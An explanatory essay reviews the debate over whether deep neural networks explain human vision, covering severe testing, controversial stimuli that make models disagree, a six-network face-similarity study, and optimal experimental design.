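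The two sides agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both accept that current networks fail to explain many findings, that networks have a place in future research, that controlled experiments are necessary, and that benchmarks and controlled experiments both test predictions. Bowers and colleagues also acknowledge some successes. For example, networks trained without labels reproduced human illusions of gloss, and Bowers's own group replicated a finding that networks are sensitive to many of the shape features that people use.

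The universality argument does protect the programme from refutation, but it provides no information about brains. The theorems apply equally to a brain that recognises animals by shape and to one that recognises them by texture. They do not establish how many units the network needs, whether training would find the right weights, or whether the network's parts would correspond to the brain's. Polynomials can likewise approximate any continuous curve over a limited range as closely as desired, which makes them useful for describing a planet's path but provides no evidence about what moves the planet.

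Golan and colleagues could accept all of this, because a language does not need supporting evidence. But then they cannot use the same argument to defend the claim that networks are the current best models of vision. That claim has to be about particular networks, which the experiments test. The language also includes some of the models their critics favour. JIM, which Bowers and colleagues praise for explaining how people perceive the relations between parts, is a neural network. The two sides disagree about which networks to build and how to test them.

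JIM recognises simple line drawings and cannot take a photograph as input. Bowers and colleagues do not think this disqualifies it. They call the ability to identify photographs "a perk, not a barrier to entry" and say that a model should be judged by whether it explains findings. They also mention models by Stephen Grossberg that reproduce many illusions, and a related model that explains some cases of crowding, in which nearby shapes make an object harder to identify. Current deep networks do not explain these cases.

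This shows that older models can be better on particular findings. But Golan and colleagues have a good point that a model covering only a few phenomena has fewer chances to fail. An altered photograph can't prove JIM wrong, for example, because JIM makes no predictions about photographs. "Best" is therefore ambiguous, since deep networks cover far more images, while some older models better explain how people perceive shape.

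Golan and colleagues credit neural networks with "unprecedented mechanistic explanations" of how people make sense of natural scenes. Bowers and colleagues dismiss this as closer to marketing than to science, which is rude but mostly justified. A network that recognises objects shows that its mechanism is sufficient for the task, but this explains human vision only if people use a similar mechanism, which is what the two groups dispute.

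Each side is partly right about the supposed false choice. Bowers and colleagues object that there is no middle ground, because an experiment either manipulates a variable to test a hypothesis or does not. But whether an experiment manipulates a variable does not depend on how natural its images are. The cat with elephant skin, for example, is a complex image based on photographs, and it comes from a controlled experiment. Golan and colleagues are right that researchers need data on images ranging from simple to natural, but natural images still require controls, as Bowers and colleagues argue. Bowers and colleagues also note that controlled experiments revealed both texture bias and adversarial images, the two failures that Golan and colleagues present as driving progress.

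They add that Golan and colleagues name no insight gained from uncontrolled studies. That may be too harsh on such studies, which can at least rule models out. A confound makes a high score ambiguous, but a low score is still evidence against a model. In the 2014 comparison, the older models did not reproduce the category structure of IT, which counted against them as complete accounts of it.

The commentary concedes that studies with natural images can be inconclusive. Its main weakness is that it does not discuss the pixel-patch simulations or explain why high scores should count as evidence of a shared mechanism. The exchange did not refute the target article's argument on that question.

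### Prediction, explanation and overstated similarity

Several other commentators defended prediction as a goal in itself. Bowers and colleagues answered that even a perfect score would not help a scientist understand how the network makes its predictions. In a controlled experiment, by contrast, a correct prediction can support an explanation because the experimenter has changed the variable in the explanation. They mentioned evolution as a theory that explains much without precisely predicting the future.

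This is a fair account of why prediction is not enough, but an explanation of vision must still predict something about new images, or nobody could check it. In the toy case, the texture model predicted well for ordinary photographs and badly for the hybrid, which suggests that what matters is whether researchers have tested a model's predictions where rival explanations disagree.

Bowers and colleagues' larger complaint was that researchers exaggerate similarities and play down differences. One of their examples was a 2021 report by Schrimpf and others that language models predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variation in brain responses to written sentences, meaning the variation that is not noise. In three of the four datasets, only 4% to 10% of the total variation was explainable, so even a perfect score left at least 90% unaccounted for. Correcting for noise is reasonable, and the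 low total does not by itself discredit the result. But the models also predicted activity in brain areas that do not specialise in language, in some analyses better than in those that do. This is more damaging because it makes it doubtful that the score measured anything specific to language.

### Severe testing and the debate in 2026

As a remedy, Bowers and colleagues propose severe testing, an idea from the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo. A severe test would very probably have shown a claim to be false if it were false. Mayo took up their argument in January 2026 in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*. As a minimum requirement, she stated that data agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of finding the claim's flaws.

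In the toy case, the claim is that the network uses shape, as the brain does. With ordinary photographs, the network gets a perfect score whether the claim is true or false, so the test has no severity. The hybrid image is a severe test because a network that relies on texture will fail it. Beating another model on ordinary photographs would not support the claim, since both could rely on texture.

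Mayo also objected to calling a network's failures "negative results" and suggested "falsifying results" instead. In statistics, a null result often means only that an experiment failed to detect an effect. If people notice a changed relation and the network does not, that result is stronger because it counts directly against the claim that the two work alike. As far as she could tell, adjusting the network until its answers match people's does not restore the claim. This is a problem for the view that each failure drives improvement, because a repaired network needs a new severe test before anyone can say it has become more like a brain.

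Mayo asked whether the field was changing, and Bowers replied under the post that there had been some progress, but not much. He welcomed a recent Brain-Score competition that invited researchers to build tests that make models fail. But he said that conferences had three times rejected MindSet, his group's toolkit of controlled experiments for testing networks. One reviewer complained that it remained unclear how to improve the models even after running the tests. This is only one side's account, and papers are rejected for many reasons, but the comment fits his complaint that reviewers want solutions more than evidence that a model is wrong.

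He also gave an example from outside vision. Centaur, a language model trained on data from psychology experiments, predicted people's behaviour better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. Bowers and others then tested its short-term memory. People can repeat about seven digits, but Centaur often recalled 256 correctly. It could also produce reaction times of one millisecond, or any other value they asked for. According to Bowers, *Nature*, which had published the model, declined to print the criticism, partly because Centaur's creators had acknowledged that it was not a theory. Their acknowledgement is a reasonable defence, but the result still shows that a model can predict behaviour very well even when its memory is very unlike a person's.

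Kriegeskorte's recent public statements are close to the critics' position on this point. In his August 2026 interview with the Zuckerman Institute, he said that when several models do equally well at telling faces apart, researchers cannot choose between them. He added that some of the models may work "in ways entirely different from how our brains solve the problem". He wants to choose images on which the models disagree. The 2023 commentary had already listed this approach among the advantages of image-computable networks. Bowers might still ask for images that isolate a single variable, such as shape.

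In November 2026, Natalia Mesa reported in The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* that several teams were investing tens of millions of dollars in foundation models of the brain, which are networks trained on vast amounts of brain data in the hope that they will keep improving as language models did. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink were among those that had released or begun building such models that year. In *The Journal of Neuroscience*, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works. Serre and Pavlick (2025) had addressed much the same question a year earlier in *From Prediction to Understanding*.

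The dispute over vision suggests that more data alone will not settle this question. A million more photographs in which shape and texture go together would make the toy model's predictions more precise without revealing that it uses the wrong feature. An accurate model could still help researchers find better experiments. They can easily run thousands of altered images through it, pick out the most informative predictions and test those on a brain. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, makes a related proposal. She accepts that current AI systems were not built to explain the brain, but thinks researchers can move closer to that goal by perturbing them, as biologists do with laboratory animals.

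Brunton and Mineault also debated whether understanding the brain requires modelling the body. *Breaking the jar*, an essay in The Transmitter, argues that the body inescapably shapes what the brain does and that models should include feedback and biomechanics. Some commentators on the 2023 article had similarly asked for networks that use vision to guide action. If they are right, a network that only classifies photographs may lack something important about human vision, however well it predicts the responses of IT.

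## Experiments designed to make models disagree

Ordinary photographs often fail to show which of several networks is most like the brain. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021), with Kriegeskorte as last author, compared nine convolutional networks with brain scans of 24 people viewing 62 images of faces, objects and places. The networks had 8 to 201 layers and 1.2 million to 138 million parameters. The study used representational similarity analysis, fitting weights to the features within each layer and then to the layers. It tested how well the fitted networks predicted new people's responses to new images.

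Before the features were reweighted, 8 of the 36 pairs of networks differed more than people differ from one another, but afterwards none did. Mobilenet scored worst of the nine networks before training and fitting, and best after both.

Storrs and colleagues concluded that the networks' similarities matter more than their differences. They also wrote that the fitted networks explained most of the explainable variance in inferior temporal cortex (IT), although the average they reported was 48.0%. The networks' similar performance could mean that their differences are unimportant for modelling IT, or that the experiment could not detect the important ones.

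Avitan and Golan examined the second possibility for behaviour, using simulations in which they knew the right answer. They fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million human judgments about which of three photographs was the odd one out. They then used one fitted network to generate artificial judgments that were as variable as people's. They refitted all 20 networks to some of these judgments and checked which network best predicted the rest, which should have been the one that generated them.

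With a few thousand judgments, it won less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. With about 100,000, a typical number for such experiments, it still won less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million it won less than 80% of the time. The mistakes often favored one network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, which won on data that other networks had generated.

This can happen because a network that is unlike people has to change a great deal to imitate them. A rival that started closer to people may then learn the changed network's judgments more easily than the original network can relearn them. Less flexible fitting made the networks easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people's judgments. The simulations covered only behaviour, so they do not show how common the problem is with brain data. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing images on which the networks disagree as one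 remedy.

### How to make a controversial image

In *Controversial stimuli* (2020), Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced a way to create controversial stimuli, which are images that two models classify differently. A person cannot agree with both models, so any answer is evidence against at least one of them.

Suppose the aim is an image that model A reads as a 7 and model B reads as a 3. Each model gives every digit a separate probability, and these need not add up to 1, because an image may contain two digits or none. The controversy score of an image is

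c = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}.

The four terms measure the degree to which model A detects a 7, model A does not detect a 3, model B detects a 3, and model B does not detect a 7. The score is the smallest term, so it is high only when all four conditions hold. The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the score works.

| Image | A: 7 | A: 3 | B: 3 | B: 7 | Score |
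|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 7 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Random pixels | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Partway through the search | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Finished image | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The search starts from random pixels. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, shifts the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats this until the score stops rising. This resembles training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. In one published example, the search took 373 steps to reach an image that one model classified as a 7 and another as a 3. Golan and colleagues accepted only images that scored at least 0.75. The search can fail, and always does if both models have exactly the same boundary between the two digits.

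Adversarial images also expose a model's mistakes, but making one requires assuming that the right answer stays the same while the image changes. Controversial images don't require this assumption, because the experimenter asks people what they see in the finished image.

### Digits and small photographs

In his interview with the Zuckerman Institute, Kriegeskorte described the two theories behind the first experiment. Under the discriminative theory, the visual system recognises a 7 by distinctive features, such as a sharp angle, a diagonal line and a horizontal line. Under the generative theory, it has a model of the many forms each digit can take, and works out which digit is there by considering what might have produced the image.

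The experiment compared nine models trained on handwritten digits. Thirty people saw 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. A model's score was the correlation between its probabilities and each person's ratings, averaged over people.

When both models in a pair were discriminative, people usually saw no digit in the image, which is evidence against both models. This happened even with a network whose training included many images of things other than digits. When one of the pair was generative, people almost always saw the digit that the generative model identified. The best model overall was an "analysis by synthesis" model, which learns to generate each digit with a separate network and measures how well each network can account for the image. Giving a discriminative model ten separate networks did not produce the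 same advantage.

A second experiment used seven models and small colour photographs from ten categories, including cats and horses. Sixty people each rated 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones. The joint energy model, a hybrid that learns both to classify images and to estimate how probable they are, performed best. A purely discriminative network with the same architecture did significantly worse. This comparison came closest in the study to isolating the effect of generative training, although the hybrid also refined its input in 20 steps before classifying it.

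A simple generative model that compares an image's pixels with stored examples came second on digits but last on photographs, so being generative was not enough by itself.

No model in either experiment reached the noise ceiling, the accuracy with which other people's average ratings predict a person's. The generative models' advantage also depended on the images, about seven-eighths of which were controversial. On ordinary digits alone, the discriminative models predicted people's ratings better, and on ordinary photographs the best model was a discriminative network first trained on ImageNet. On controversial photographs, the hybrid was not significantly better than networks trained to resist adversarial images. It performed best overall because it did fairly well on both kinds of photograph.

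In pilot runs of the second experiment, some people gave zero ratings to every image that did not look natural. Golan and colleagues therefore told participants that every image contained a hint of at least one category, and offered a bonus for detecting hard-to-recognise objects. This made the ratings more informative, but it may also have led people to report objects they would not otherwise have seen.

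In the interview, Kriegeskorte concluded that vision combines a fast discriminative guess with generative computations. The experimental results are compatible with this view, but those for ordinary images give it little support.

### Six networks and 864 people

The most thorough test so far is a May 2026 study of faces, *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*. Guo, Schütt and colleagues gave six networks the same 16-layer architecture and trained them on different tasks or images. Kriegeskorte and Golan jointly supervised the work.

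Two of the networks learned to identify people, one from photographs and the other from synthetic faces. Two more, one for each kind of image, were autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. The fifth learned inverse rendering, the task of recovering the shape, texture, expression, pose and lighting that produced a synthetic face. The sixth learned to name objects in ImageNet photographs.

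The 864 participants saw six pairs of faces at a time and arranged the pairs along a line by how different the two faces in each looked. A network's prediction for a pair was the distance between its responses to the two faces, and its score was the rank correlation between its ordering of the pairs and a participant's. Guo and colleagues fitted no weights to the judgments and only chose each network's best layer, using data from other participants.

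The experiment used synthetic faces seen from the front, synthetic faces with turned heads, and photorealistic faces from an image generator. For each kind, half the sets contained random pairs and half contained controversial ones. Twelve people judged each of the 72 sets.

To make a controversial set, a program treated each network in turn as if it were the human participant. It calculated the correlation between that network's judgments and those of a second copy trained from different random weights, then subtracted the correlation between the network's judgments and those of the best rival. Calling this difference d, the program adjusted the settings of the face generators to raise the average of −e^(−10d), within limits that kept the results looking like faces. This quantity is −2.72 when d is −0.1, −0.37 when d is 0.1, and about −0.002 when d is 0.6, so the average rises most when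 d increases for networks that are still easy to confuse.

The table lists the leading networks and, in brackets, how far the best of them fell below the noise ceiling. The gaps are differences in Fisher's z, a transformed correlation that is easier to compare statistically.

| Type of face | Random pairs | Controversial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, frontal | No significant differences (0.140) | Inverse rendering, object naming, and both photo-trained face networks (0.246) |
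| Synthetic, turned | Inverse rendering, identification from synthetic faces, autoencoder trained on photos (0.501) | Inverse rendering, autoencoder trained on photos (0.471) |
| Photorealistic | Identification from photos (0.420) | Object naming, identification from photos (0.523) |

Controversial pairs often made differences between models much clearer. On frontal faces, inverse rendering led the autoencoder trained on synthetic faces by 0.031 with random pairs, which was not a significant difference. The lead was 0.255 with controversial pairs. On turned faces, it grew from 0.067 with random pairs to 0.315 with controversial ones.

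Guo and colleagues found that the networks trained on object naming, identification from photographs and inverse rendering matched human judgments better than the other three when all conditions were pooled. The differences among these top three were at most 0.018 and not significant. The best network scored 0.148 above the worst but 0.443 below the noise ceiling, so it was still far from matching human judgments.

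Guo and colleagues suggest that the best-performing models all emphasize stable features of a face or object over changes in pose and lighting. The results for turned heads do not fit this well, because the network that identified people from photographs came last of the six with random pairs and fifth with controversial ones.

They also found that networks trained on photographs usually beat those trained on synthetic faces. For controversial frontal faces, the advantage was 0.085 for identification and 0.224 for autoencoding, even though the test faces were synthetic. But for controversial turned faces, the identification network trained on synthetic faces beat the one trained on photographs by 0.189. They acknowledge that similarity between the training and test images may explain part of this pattern. For example, the inverse rendering network did best on faces from the generator that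 produced its training images.

These results also complicate Kriegeskorte's view of generative perception. Two discriminative networks did as well overall as inverse rendering, which recovers the causes of an image, and both autoencoders, which learn to generate images, did worse.

### Choosing the most informative experiment

Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte made the general case for such experiments in an August 2026 review for *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, "Making models disagree to learn how brains compute". According to the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), they argue that neural networks are so flexible that very different models can look equally consistent with the data, and that experiments should test models where they disagree most. They connect this approach to Bayesian optimal experimental design, in which a researcher picks the experiment expected to remove the most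 uncertainty.

If models A and B are equally likely to be right, there is one bit of uncertainty about which one is. An image of an ordinary 7 removes none of it, because both models predict that people will answer "7". For a controversial image, A might give a 90% chance of "7", 5% of "3" and 5% of "neither", while B gives 90% to "3" and 5% to each of the others. If a person answers "7", the probability that A is right rises from 50% to about 95%. Averaged over the possible answers, the image removes about 0.67 bits of uncertainty.

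Golan and colleagues had called this the ideal approach in 2020 but found it hard to apply to deep networks without strong assumptions, so they used the simpler controversy score. The face study came closer to the ideal by optimising a whole set of images for all six networks at once and allowing for differences between two copies of the same network.

If the person in the example answers "neither", A and B remain equally likely, although both gave that answer only a 5% chance, because the calculation compares the candidates only with each other and assumes that one of them is right. Researchers need a separate check, such as the noise ceiling, to find out whether all of them are wrong. Kriegeskorte told the Zuckerman Institute that "we usually find that all our current models are wrong", but that this does not discourage him because some are clearly less wrong than others.

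### Unusual images and the convergence hypothesis

Images can separate models without being optimised to do so. In *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2025) scanned eight people while they viewed 284 artificial images, including noise, gratings, single words and altered scenes. The same people had viewed thousands of natural scenes in an earlier project.

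Gifford and colleagues fitted encoding models to the responses to natural scenes, then tested them on new natural scenes and on the artificial images. They compared AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, with a vision transformer, a newer type of network. On natural scenes, AlexNet did better in lower visual areas and the transformer in higher ones, by at most 10 percentage points of explainable variance. On artificial images, the transformer did better in both, by up to 25 points. The maximum difference between two networks with the same architecture but different training also grew, from 5 points on natural scenes to 10 on artificial images, where the self-supervised network did better.

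This study used brain responses, so it shows that the problem with ordinary images extends beyond behaviour. However, the artificial images mainly produced signals in early and intermediate visual areas, so the study provides less evidence about IT. Researchers can also use a network to design images that drive particular neurons, as in the V4 experiment described earlier. This tests one network rigorously, but a rival network might have produced equally effective images.

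Another explanation for the ties is that networks are becoming more alike. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow and learn to do more, their representations converge because they all model the same world. If brains are part of this convergence, the tie that Storrs and colleagues found may reflect a real similarity among the networks rather than a weakness of the experiment.

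The face study shows why agreement on ordinary images is weak evidence for this hypothesis. With random faces, layers from different networks often predicted similar patterns of dissimilarity. With controversial faces, each network's predictions were clearly distinct from the others'. But the hypothesis is about what happens as networks become larger and more capable, and the six networks in the study shared an architecture from 2014. A better test would be to optimise images to make networks of increasing size disagree, and see whether disagreements become harder to find.

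### Would this satisfy the critics?

Golan and colleagues describe synthetic controversial images as a severe test because a model has to predict responses to images far from those it was trained on. One objection is that vision did not evolve to interpret optimised noise. Still, people's answers to such images are not arbitrary, since other people's ratings predicted them better than any model did. The face study avoids much of the problem by using images that still look like faces. But model rankings from strange images may be a poor guide to everyday vision, as the reversals on ordinary digits and photographs suggest.

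Bowers and colleagues would also object that the search for a controversial image changes whatever raises the score and does not isolate one variable. If one network relied on shape and another on texture, the search might well produce something like the cat with elephant skin. People's answers would favour the shape network, but a researcher would still have to work out that shape was the reason and then vary shape separately to confirm it.

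The face study partly meets this demand. It held the architecture fixed while changing the training, and tested faces with and without turned heads. But it had only one network for each combination of task and training images, so some of the differences may come from details of how each network was built. Training several networks with different architectures on each task would show whether the task itself makes a network's judgments more humanlike.
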